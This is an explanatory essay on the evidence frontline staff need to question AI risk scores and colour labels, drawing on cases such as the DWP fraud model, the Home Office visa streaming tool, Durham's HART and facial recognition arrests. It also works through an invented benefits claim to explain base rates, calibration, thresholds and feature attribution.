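# What frontline staff need in order to challenge an AI recommendation

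## The decision, the operator and the meaning of usable evidence

A frontline AI-assisted decision is one that a member of staff makes about a particular person with an AI system's output on the screen. The person may be a patient, a benefit claimant, a suspect or a child whom a teacher has reported as at risk. The output may be a score, a coloured label, a ranked list of options or a paragraph of advice. Any output that points towards a decision counts as a recommendation, and the operator is the member of staff who receives it and has to act. Organisations that use these tools usually leave the final decision to the operator, and often present this arrangement as the main safeguard against the tool's mistakes. How well it works depends a good deal on what the operator can find out before acting.

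In a hospital, an AI recommendation can arrive before anyone has examined the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse responded to the flag by telling Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. A large, fast dose of fluid is dangerous for someone whose kidneys have failed. He objected, but according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slow infusion only after a physician stepped in.

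Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, the repayable sums that new claimants can take while they wait for their first benefit payment. The model passes high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes requests from a control group in with the referrals. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had picked out.

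In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers read reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports. The county randomly chose some teams that could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 after discussing a report. The score represented the risk that the child would be living away from home within two years. It was calculated from 460 items of historical data and did not use the report the team had just read.

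The operator is in a different position from everyone else with an interest in these tools. A buyer compares products months ahead, using average performance over thousands of cases, and an auditor reviews thousands of cases after they are finished. DWP's analysts did such a review for 2024–25. Their fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred claimants in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although fewer of those referrals proved correct. Only an audit can produce such a finding, and it is a good reason to retrain the model, as DWP has said it will. But an employee with one request on the screen cannot tell from it whether this claimant is honest. The claimant knows, but often hears about the decision only afterwards and may never learn that a model had a part in it.

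The operator is deciding a single case and has little time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, ranging from one to 40. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes another American county where a screening team takes up to four reports in a one-hour session. In Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, by Thea Snow, social workers from several London boroughs say their employers expect them to process 10 to 15 cases a day.

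Operators also answer for the result personally. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a police detective, whom he accuses of arresting him for cheque fraud on a facial recognition match alone. The judge also held that, at this stage, the detective does not have qualified immunity, the doctrine that can shield American officials from personal liability (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The allegations about what the detective did or failed to check have not been proven. Doctors face a similar risk. Lawton, Porter and Habli ran simulated consultations with clinicians from Britain's National Health Service and concluded in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025) that clinicians are liable both when they follow a bad recommendation and when they reject a good one. They call the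 clinician a "liability sink" who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the people who designed or bought the system.

### Four tests of usable evidence

More information does not necessarily help the operator. Lawton and colleagues warn that too much distracts the clinician from the patient, while too little leaves the clinician unwilling to trust the tool. Usable evidence is information that an operator can check in the time available and that could change the decision. US law on clinical software includes a related idea, that the professional should be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. Four tests identify usable evidence.

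Usable evidence has to concern the case at hand. The dialysis catheter qualified because it belonged to the woman on the bed. DWP's finding that its model is around three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection does not qualify, because it describes the referrals as a group and applies equally to the honest and dishonest requests among them. Much of what Lawton and colleagues want suppliers to tell clinicians is also general: the tool's intended purpose, the settings in which the supplier validated it, the limits of its training data, and its decision thresholds. Operators need those facts to judge how much weight a flag deserves and where to look hardest, but they cannot use them to settle an individual case.

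The operator must also be able to check the information against something other than the model. Investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, ran surveillance footage of a man selling a stolen car through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that time cards showed him at work during the sale. An employer's time card owes nothing to the software, so it passes. The investigators also showed a photo lineup to the witness and his brother, which looks like independent confirmation and is not. The American Civil Liberties Union explained why in a lawsuit over a similar arrest: the software selects a face because it resembles the culprit's, so a witness who picks that face out may be responding to the same resemblance. (The sheriff's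 office says it is wrong to assume that the match was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest.)

Staff also need evidence they can check in the time they have. A nurse can see a catheter while examining the patient, and the Douglas County teams read through a family's history in about three minutes on average. A full account of how the model weighs its 460 inputs would not work for these teams, who had three hours' training on the tool. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the materials, and some did not know which records the score drew on. The time available depends on the decision, though, and police work often allows more than an emergency room. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, arrested for bank fraud based on a facial match and a comparison with her driving licence photo and social media accounts. Her bank records, which her lawyer eventually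 asked for, showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Such records take longer to get than a patient takes to examine, but a detective investigating a past fraud can usually wait for them.

Finally, evidence is usable only if a different answer would change the action. The Douglas County caseworkers did not consider a parent's regular drinking enough to start an investigation, so confirming that a mother drinks most evenings would not have changed their decision. A child's statement that her mother drives her while drunk would meet this condition, because the team would investigate with it and might not without it.

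Information that fails one of these tests may still be true and important to somebody else. Hart's observation passed all four, but he still needed a physician's backing because having the evidence did not give him the authority to act on it.

### Automation bias and the opposite fault

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated tool without adequate checking. It produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, as Hart would have done by giving the full dose. An error of omission occurs when an operator overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when nobody in the same emergency room closely examines a septic patient whom the system missed. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because there was no recommendation to dispute.

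Experience does not seem to protect people much against wrong AI recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-generated suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is a small study of one task, and Snow notes other research in which less experienced public sector staff were more prone to the bias. But the radiologists were specialists doing their own job, so beginners are not the only people who make this error. EDPS also cites aviation research that may explain it. The research suggests that once people have accepted a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contrary information or stop searching for it, and that time pressure makes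 this worse.

DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating is one response, since employees cannot defer to a rating they do not see. It also protects the department's statistics. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee declines the request, so if employees could see the rating, the model would look more accurate each time they deferred to it. However, hiding the rating also means that employees do not know what made a request look suspicious, so they have to review all of it and cannot check the model's grounds.

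The opposite fault is to reject good advice. Snow calls this algorithmic aversion and illustrates it with an imagined social worker who resents the tool and never reads its briefings. The real caseworkers in Douglas County were less hostile, but the scores rarely changed their decisions. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score did so, both towards investigating, and no statistically significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers questioned a score only when it disagreed with the team's view. They then looked for faults in the tool, such as relying too heavily on history or leaving out the family's present circumstances.

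They may often have been right. The model did not use the current report, but the meeting transcripts don't cover what later happened to the children. Their selective checking is more worrying, because a team that examines only the scores it dislikes will accept any wrong score that matches its own view.

Ignoring a useful tool can also do harm. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together? (2025)* reports a randomised field trial of a child protection score. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the tool made interventions more accurate and reduced hospital-reported injuries to children. The trial offers suggestive evidence that workers redirected investigations to children who were more likely to be harmed, whatever risk the algorithm had predicted for them, so the benefit may not have come from following the score. The number of overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation,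 is therefore a poor measure of how well operators are doing unless we also know which recommendations were wrong.

### An invented case: Ms A's claim

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and overpays on 200 of them, or 2 percent, whether through fraud, an honest mistake by the claimant or a mistake by the office. That rate is plausible. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 were between zero and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5 percent by value.

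The invented office has a tool that scores each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim scores 70 or more, the tool marks it red and recommends suspending payment. If it scores from 40 to 69, the tool marks it amber and recommends asking for documents. Claims below 40 are green, and the office pays them. Ms A is self-employed, and her claim scores 71.

Suspension would stop money that she may be living on, and she may well be owed every penny of it. Before suspending her payment, her caseworker would need to know:

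1. What the 71 means. It could be a 71 percent chance of overpayment, a ranking against other claims, or just a number on the wrong side of a line.
2. How many of the claims that the tool marks red turn out to involve an overpayment.
3. Which facts about Ms A produced the score, and what rule or pattern the tool applied to them.
4. Whether those facts are correct, current and complete, and what the tool put in place of anything missing. Self-employed earnings can swing from month to month, so last spring's figure may mislead.
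5. How firm the score is. Two points fewer and the recommendation would have been a request for documents.
6. Whether an AI-written summary of her file, if there is one, matches the file.
7. What the supplier tested, on whose claims, and whether self-employed people were among them.
8. What information about the tool the law obliges someone to give the caseworker.
9. What the caseworker may do instead of suspending payment, who has to agree, and how to record the reasons.
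10. How often caseworkers in this office let a wrong red through, which nobody can tell from Ms A's file alone.

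## Why a bare score or a traffic-light label is not enough

In the invented example, the caseworker who opens Ms A's claim sees the number 71 and the colour red. To use either, she has to know what outcome the tool predicts. This one predicts overpayment from any cause, so a caseworker who reads red as "probably a fraudster" has mistaken it for a much harsher prediction. She also has to know what period the prediction covers. Douglas County's child welfare score covered the next two years, which is little help to someone deciding whether a child is safe tonight. Finally, she has to know whom the tool compares Ms A with. Self-employed people may score higher than employees because their earnings vary more, so 71 could be high for claimants in general but ordinary for a self-employed one.

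Staff also need to know the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is among the cases the tool assesses. In the invented office it is 2 percent. A flag for a rare outcome will be wrong more often than one for a common outcome, even if the tool is equally good at telling cases apart.

### Counting the colours

Suppose the office went back over all 10,000 of last year's claims and established which ones it had overpaid. The invented results look like this:

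| Band | Score | Claims | Overpaid | Correct | Share overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70–100 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Amber | 40–69 | 500 | 85 | 415 | 17% |
| Green | 0–39 | 9,350 | 40 | 9,310 | 0.4% |
| All | 0–100 | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

The positive predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right. It is 50 percent for red (75 of 150 cases) and 17 percent for amber (85 of 500). If the office counts both colours as flags, it is about 25 percent (160 of 650). A manager could therefore say that the same tool's flags are right half the time or a quarter of the time, depending on whether amber counts as a flag.

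A red claim is 25 times as likely as the average claim to involve an overpayment, yet about half of red claims are correct. Such multiples are hard to use without the base rate. For example, DWP says its advances model is around three times better than random selection. If 2 percent of all requests were fraudulent, that would mean 6 percent of referred requests were, but if the base rate were 20 percent, it would mean 60 percent. An employee should approach referrals very differently in these two cases.

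The dependence on the base rate can be written as a formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of overpaid claims that the tool marks red, and *f* the share of correct claims that it marks red:

positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In the invented office, *s* is 75 out of 200, or 37.5 percent, and *f* is 75 out of 9,800, or about 0.77 percent. With *b* at 2 percent, the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives the 50 percent in the table. Suppose a neighbouring office overpaid only 1 percent of its claims and used the same tool, with *s* and *f* unchanged. Of 10,000 claims, about 38 overpaid ones and 76 correct ones would turn red, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 33 percent. A caseworker who transferred from the first office to the second would see the same red label, but it would be wrong about two times in three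 instead of one in two.

The green row is the hardest to fill in. The office pays green claims without checking them, so staff don't come across the 40 overpayments in their ordinary work. Claimants have little reason to report them and may not know about them. If the office counted only what its caseworkers found, it would record 160 overpayments, put its base rate at 1.6 percent and conclude that the tool had caught everything, when it had missed one in five. The office can correct this only by picking some green claims at random and investigating them as thoroughly as the reds. If caseworkers instead chose the greens that looked odd to them, they would find more overpayments than is typical of green claims. A random sample of 1,000 would turn up about four, which is not many to base a rate on, but without the sample the office has no rate at all. The control group that DWP mixes in with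 its model's referrals can serve a similar purpose, because it shows what staff find in requests the model did not pick.

### What kind of number 71 is

Many people will read 71 as a 71 percent chance of overpayment. That reading is safe only if the score is a calibrated probability. In a calibrated system, about 30 of every 100 claims given a 30 percent chance of overpayment turn out to be overpaid, and the same match holds for other scores. Every red claim in the table scores at least 70, so calibrated scores would mean at least 105 overpayments among the 150 red claims. The table shows only 75. The gap is larger for amber, where calibrated scores would mean at least 200 overpaid claims and the table shows 85. A caseworker who reads the 71 as a percentage will think Ms A more likely to have been overpaid than the evidence supports.

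The 71 is a point on the model's own scale and has no unit. It isn't a percentile rank either, because then around 3,000 of the 10,000 claims would score 70 or more, and only 150 do. The order of the scores is still informative, because red claims go wrong more often than amber ones, and amber more often than green. Ms A's claim is among the 150 highest, the top 1.5 percent.

A rank in the top 1.5 percent can sound damning even in a year when the office overpays nobody, because some claims will always rank that high. A rank also depends on the other claims. If a few hundred riskier claims arrived next month, Ms A would move down the list even though nothing about her had changed.

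Face recognition software produces a similarity score. It converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. In a police search, it compares the face from the surveillance footage with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones. The score does not account for the chance that the culprit is in the database, and a search for someone who isn't there can still return whoever resembles him most.

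The chance that a match is right also depends on the size of the database. Suppose that one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to get the same score as he would. A search of 10,000 faces would probably return no such person, but a search of two million would return about 20, so even with the culprit in the database, only about one in 21 of these matches would be right. The percentage on the screen would be the same in both searches. For the same reason, the 85 percent match in Jalil Richardson's case did not mean there was an 85 percent probability that he had sold the stolen car.

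### The line between two colours

Converting a score to a colour loses information. In the invented office, a claim that scores 69 is amber and one that scores 71 is red, although the two may differ very little. A claim that scores 99 is also red, and looks exactly like Ms A's on the screen.

The 50 percent for red is an average over scores from 70 to 100, and it may not hold for a claim at the bottom of the band. The 75 overpaid claims could be spread evenly, but the table would also fit 40 of them being among 50 claims that scored 90 or more and 35 among the 100 that scored from 70 to 89. In that second case, a claim like Ms A's has about a 35 percent chance of being overpaid, so "red, right half the time" would overstate the chance for her claim, even though it is accurate for the band as a whole.

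Choosing 70 as the threshold, the score at which the label changes, involved a judgement about how serious each kind of mistake is. At 70, the office that follows every recommendation suspends 150 people, one wrongly for every overpayment it prevents. Lowering the threshold for suspension to 40 would prevent another 85 overpayments but wrongly suspend another 415 people, nearly five for each additional overpayment prevented. Whether one wrongful suspension per overpayment is acceptable, and five too many, is a judgement that depends on how long a suspension lasts, whether the claimant has savings, and how easily the office can get money back.

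Staff capacity also often affects where the line between amber and red is set. An office with enough investigators for 150 red claims a year has a reason to put the line where 150 claims fall above it. If two investigators leave, a manager may raise the line to 75, and Ms A's claim turns amber. A caseworker who believes that red describes the claimant would rightly be puzzled. The supplier's engineers, a finance director or a manager who has since moved on may have chosen the line, and the caseworker who has to ring Ms A seldom finds out which.

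### The Home Office's visa streaming tool

In 2015, Britain's Home Office began using a "streaming tool" to mark visa applications green, amber or red before an entry clearance officer decided whether to grant a visa. Its visa directorate handled about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016. Bolt, the government's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) and again in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020).

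It was never quite clear what red predicted. The Home Office gave the tool records of immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions, which suggests that red meant a risk of abuse. But Bolt reports that red was defined as an application "appearing to have a greater likelihood of refusal". The officer decides whether to refuse, so it is circular for her to treat a forecast of that decision as a reason for making it.

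His figures for Croydon, in south London, cover visit visas in January and February 2017:

| Colour | Applications | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The 51 percent for red reflects officers' decisions, and nobody had established what the refused applicants would have done in Britain, so it is not a positive predictive value. The tool may have sorted applications well and officers may have judged each one on its merits, or officers may have relied on the colour. The table fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, the Home Office would have had to hide the colour from some officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw it, much as Douglas County gave the score to randomly chosen teams.

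Croydon granted 72 percent of the red applications to settle in Britain and 63 percent of the amber ones in the same two months, the reverse of what the colours imply. Bolt gives no counts, and there may have been few applications, but an officer looking at a red settlement application would have wanted to know these rates.

The colour also determined how closely officers examined an application. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day, or 35 ambers, or 25 reds. Bolt calculates that 137 decisions a day, a peak reached in Istanbul, allowed just over three minutes each, which implies a working day of about seven hours. In a day of that length, Croydon's targets allowed less than six minutes for a green application, 12 for an amber one and about 17 for a red one. In Sheffield, according to Bolt's later report, junior officers decided the green and amber student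 applications while more senior colleagues took the reds. An application that the tool had wrongly marked green would therefore go to a less experienced officer with less time to check it.

Disagreeing with the colour took extra work. By the second inspection, officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application. They also needed it to refuse a green one, unless further checks had been made or adverse information had come in. No such rule applied to decisions that matched the colour. Internal guidance barred managers from setting an expected grant rate for each colour, because that "may lead to unconscious bias". But the rules on reviewing decisions included the comment that the number of refused greens "should be minimal". In 2017 managers had told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator, but Bolt writes that the managers appeared to use it to justify decisions the inspectors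 disputed.

The evidence that officers followed the label is stronger for green than for red. Officers granted 55 percent of red visitor applications from Africa in 2019, and Bolt watched one officer grant two linked red applications after satisfying himself about the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travelling. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. Officers granted 99.5 percent of green applications from Africa, and he was less sure that anyone was assessing those individually. He had warned in his first report that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", which the Home Office strongly disputed. Staff at all four centres he visited for his second report had some concerns about relying too much on the tool and losing their own skill in judging risk.

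The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) brought a legal claim that the Home Office's visa streaming tool was irrational and discriminated unlawfully, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). Nationality was one of the factors the tool scored. JCWI argued that this created a feedback loop, in which officers refused more applicants of a "suspect" nationality and the refusals then justified keeping it on the list of suspect nationalities. This summary of the argument comes from JCWI's own barristers, in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). No judge ruled on the argument, because the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020. Its letter, which Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa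 algorithm* quotes, promised a redesign by 30 October.

The replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, is named for the complexity of the application and no longer for the risk posed by the applicant. The Home Office says that inspectors who examined it in the winter of 2022–23 found it generally accurate in routing work and accepted that the ethical issues with the old tool had been "designed out", though this is the department's own account of a report on itself. Still, an officer needs less judgement to handle a label that only routes work to someone with the right skills than one that marks the applicant as high risk.

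### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

After an arrest, a police custody officer decides whether to bail, detain or prosecute the suspect, or to use some alternative to prosecution. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with a Cambridge criminologist, Geoffrey Barnes, to support that decision. HART labelled suspects as high, moderate or low risk. Much more is known about how accurate these labels were than about the visa colours, mainly because of a master's thesis by one of the force's own staff, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016). Urwin ran the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 and checked what happened to each suspect over the next two years. The data were independent of the model, but Barnes supervised the thesis.

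HART is a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees that each reach their own answer. It has 509 trees, built from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Every tree votes for high, moderate or low, and the label with the most votes wins. High means a new serious offence within 24 months, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. Moderate means a new offence that is not serious, and low means none. Worked out from Urwin's figures and rounded, the results for each label were:

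| HART label | Share of all forecasts | Serious offence | Other offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate | 51% | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low | 31% | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| All suspects | 100% | 12% | 48% | 40% |

Suspects labelled "high" were nearly three times as likely as the average suspect to go on to commit a serious offence, but two out of three of them did not. A custody officer could not have known either fact from the label alone.

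In practice, HART forecast arrests, so an "offence" in this table does not imply a conviction. In three of the cases Urwin describes, the model forecast low risk but the statistics count the suspect as a serious offender, which was the kind of error the force feared most. One suspect was later arrested for rape and another for sexual offences involving a child, and the police took no further action in either case. A court found the third not guilty of arson and grievous bodily harm. An officer deciding about someone's liberty ought to know that HART forecast arrests, and might reasonably give less weight to the forecast in a neighbourhood that the police patrol heavily.

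The labels hid close votes. In one case 248 trees voted high, 242 moderate and 19 low, so the label was high by six votes out of 509. Police did not arrest the suspect again in the following two years. In the arson case 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high, so the label was low although most of the trees had voted for a higher risk. These are forecasts that HART would have made in 2013, before it was running. Had it been live, the six votes might have mattered a good deal. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, an academic study of HART, explains that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that the force was testing. Suspects who completed it avoided prosecution, and those with a high label could not join, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. Moderate was therefore the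 best label for a suspect who hoped to stay out of court, but nobody would infer that from the labels alone.

Durham itself decided that a low forecast followed by a serious offence was the worst error, and the model's builders set it to avoid that error by accepting more false alarms. In the 2013 data, 108 low forecasts were followed by a serious offence, while 332 suspects labelled high were not arrested for anything. This preference is defensible for a police force, but it means that the "high" label partly reflected how cautious Durham wanted to be. An officer who took the label as a neutral estimate would have allowed for the risk twice, once through the label and again through his own caution.

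The hit rate for high labels also changed over time, though the label on the screen stayed the same. When the model was built, 48.5 percent of high labels were expected to prove right. On the 2013 cases, 33.8 percent did. Urwin points out that such falls are normal with new data and that recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes says that a human may adapt at once when circumstances change, while a tool like this needs frequent updates with recent data.

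In autumn 2016 Urwin had custody officers make their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. They rated 6 percent of suspects high, compared with HART's 15 percent, and agreed with only about one in ten of its high labels. Officers who did see the labels would therefore have been surprised by many of the high ones, with no way to tell which were right. EDPS presents HART as a classic case of automation bias and says that officers frequently followed its recommendations, but it gives no figures. Durham police told BBC News, in *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, that HART was only one element in the decision. The data that could show how far the labels influenced decisions are missing. According to Fair Trials, which wants such tools banned, the force has not released figures on how many people it charged or diverted after an assessment.

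The same group did obtain the number of high-risk labels, 3,292. If the hit rate from 2013 held, around 1,100 were right and 2,200 were wrong. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force did so because of the effort needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements.

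### What labels do well

Colour labels are still useful. An office with 2.9 million applications a year has to sort them somehow, and Bolt, despite his criticism, called sorting them by risk sensible. A label takes a second to read and lets a manager send difficult cases to experienced people. It can also be tied directly to an action, whereas a number between 0 and 100 can't be until someone has decided what to do at each score.

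Labels are also consistent. Barnes argues that every custody officer develops his own rules and weighs the same facts differently, while HART applied one set of rules to everybody. A suspect might well prefer that consistency. Thompson reports that Barnes's follow-up of people arrested in 2016 and 2017 found HART right 53.8 percent of the time and custody officers 52.2 percent. The gap was wider for low forecasts, where HART was right in 79 percent of cases and the officers in 67 percent.

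When a tool applies the same rules to every application, a mistake in those rules can affect a whole centre's work at once, which one careless officer could not do. Staff in Croydon told inspectors that when somebody temporarily deleted a single question from the streaming tool, applications that would normally have been green came out amber.

The other advantage of a colour is that it is harder to mistake for a percentage. A caseworker who sees 71 may think Ms A has a 71 percent chance of being overpaid. One who sees only red won't make that error, but she may make a worse one. Hiding the number therefore helps only if she gets accurate information in its place.

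### What has to come with a label

EDPS recommends that systems give operators a confidence score, to help them assess how reliable an output is. This is reasonable, but a confidence score is one more number, and "confidence: 71 percent" would raise all the same questions as the 71 did. An operator needs at least four facts in words: the outcome that the tool predicts, the hit rate for that band, the distance from the threshold, and the action that the label triggers. For Ms A's invented claim they fit into a few lines:

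> This tool predicts whether we are overpaying a claim for any reason, including our own mistakes. Last year 150 claims scored 70 or more, and we were overpaying 75 of them. This claim scored 71, so it is red. At 69 it would have been amber. The recommendation is to suspend payment for a red claim and to ask for documents for an amber one.

The counts are there because "75 of 150" is harder to misunderstand than "50 percent accurate" and shows how many cases the rate is based on. The words "last year" matter too, as Durham's experience with its high label suggests. If the office had enough cases, it could give the rate for claims that scored between 70 and 79, which would fit Ms A's claim better than the rate for the whole band.

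Some organisations would be unable to complete the notice. The Home Office could have told its officers how many red applications their colleagues had refused, but that figure does not show how often red was right, and presenting it as if it did would have encouraged officers to refuse more. The accurate entry would have been "We do not know how often red is right", which would also have given managers a reason to find out. The Home Office's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response* records the inspector's recommendation that the department publish a plain explanation of the tool and set up an auditable review of all three colours.

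Ms A's caseworker can see from the notice that the odds are about even and that two points separate a suspension from a letter. Asking for documents now looks like the better choice, because it would help show whether the claim is one of the 75 that the office is overpaying, and it would not stop Ms A's money in the meantime. But she cannot tell from the notice which half of the red claims Ms A's belongs to, and for that she needs the facts that produced the score.

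## Tracing a recommendation back to the facts of the case

With the notice on Ms A's claim, her caseworker has roughly even odds. To improve those odds, the caseworker has to work back from the 71 to the decision basis, which is the facts about Ms A that the tool used and the rule or pattern it applied to them. The decision basis has several layers, and the caseworker would check each against something different.

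### The layers of a decision basis

The inputs come at the bottom. They are the items of information about this person that went into the score, and each came from a particular record with a particular date. Suppose Ms A's are these:

| Input | Value | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Self-employed | Claim form | April |
| Declared earnings | £900 a month | Claim form | April |
| Money paid into her bank account | £1,600 in the month | Bank statement | September |
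| Home addresses in the past two years | Three | Benefit records | September |
| Reply to the office's last letter | 12 days late | Case system | July |
| Earlier overpayments | None | Benefit records | September |

The dates show that the tool compared September's bank payments with earnings that Ms A declared in April, which staff could not tell from the values alone. This is a problem because a self-employed person may earn quite different amounts in those two months.

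The next step up from the inputs is the rule or pattern the tool applies to them. Some tools apply a written rule, such as a legal limit on savings, and a caseworker can look it up and argue about whether it covers the case. A machine-learning model applies a pattern from past cases. In the invented office, claimants who received more money in the bank than they had declared were overpaid more often, so the model adds a point for every £25 of difference. No lawmaker or manager chose that rule, and a pattern that fits past cases can still be a poor guide to the next one. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. The model's forecasts would go wrong if a hospital's priests changed whom they visited.

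The model then applies the pattern to the person. Ms A's bank payments exceed her declared earnings by £700, which adds 28 points. The calculation is seldom this simple in real models. Durham's HART counted the votes of 509 decision trees, and no custody officer could have traced a suspect's case through all of them. Developers therefore produce simplified accounts of what a model did, and these are usually what they mean by "explanations".

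The last layer is the relevant information that the tool did not have. Ms A's tool has no access to her invoices, the reasons for the payments into her account or what she told the office on the phone last week. Software can't list facts that nobody gave it, but it can list the kinds of fact it never uses. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, explored this idea in interviews with 12 child protection call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose tool produces a score from 1 to 20 much like Douglas County's. The researchers showed them sketches of possible changes to the screen. One sketch put the factors behind a score next to factors that the tool could not take into account, and six of the eight workers who saw it found it helpful. One supervisor expected it to provide better evidence for overriding a score when the main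 factors had little relevance to the case. The researchers collected opinions about the sketches but did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

### Explaining a score and checking an answer

A caseworker could understand all of this and still not know whether the office is overpaying Ms A. An explanation of how the model reached 71 is not evidence that red is the right label, though a screen headed "Why this claim is red" can easily seem to provide both.

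Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone deciding a single case only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. They think it hardly matters to that person whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. In one of their examples, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. The highlights may look convincing because the reviewer did praise the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. In their other example, a program gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence, however the program arrived at it.

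Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The test was whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, by their classification, the explanation did not make the answer checkable. The combination clearly failed the test in 21 of these, and in the other three a bare recommendation with a confidence score did just as well as one with an explanation. In the remaining five tasks, which included trivia questions and mazes, the explanation did make the answer checkable and the combination passed every time. This split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The test is also hard to pass, since an explanation can improve a person's decisions and still leave them worse than the system's own.

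By this argument, explanations are unlikely to help staff check forecasts about people. No explanation lets anyone check today whether a child will be living away from home in two years. Ms A's caseworker is in a better position, because documents can show whether the office is overpaying Ms A. The caseworker needs an explanation that identifies the right document.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution lists how much each input pushed the score up or down. One common method, SHAP, starts from an average score and works out how far the score moves when the program puts in this person's value for one input, averaged over many combinations of the others. Another, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Both only approximate what the model did. Ms A's attribution might look like this:

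| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting point: an average claim | 20 |
| Bank payments £700 above declared earnings | +28 |
| Self-employed | +12 |
| Three addresses in two years | +8 |
| Late reply to a letter | +5 |
| No earlier overpayments | −2 |
| Ms A's score | 71 |

If the caseworker has ten minutes, she should use them to check the bank payments. The list also shows that 12 of the points are for being self-employed. Ms A is self-employed, so the caseworker has nothing to investigate there.

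Staff can easily misread the +28. It measures only the effect of the bank payments on the score, and would be the same whether the money was undeclared income or a birthday present. The division of points can also depend on the method used. Self-employment and uneven bank payments tend to go together, so a method has to split the points between them, and a different method may split them differently. Because every line with a plus sign looks like a ground for suspicion, four ordinary facts about a person can together look like evidence of wrongdoing.

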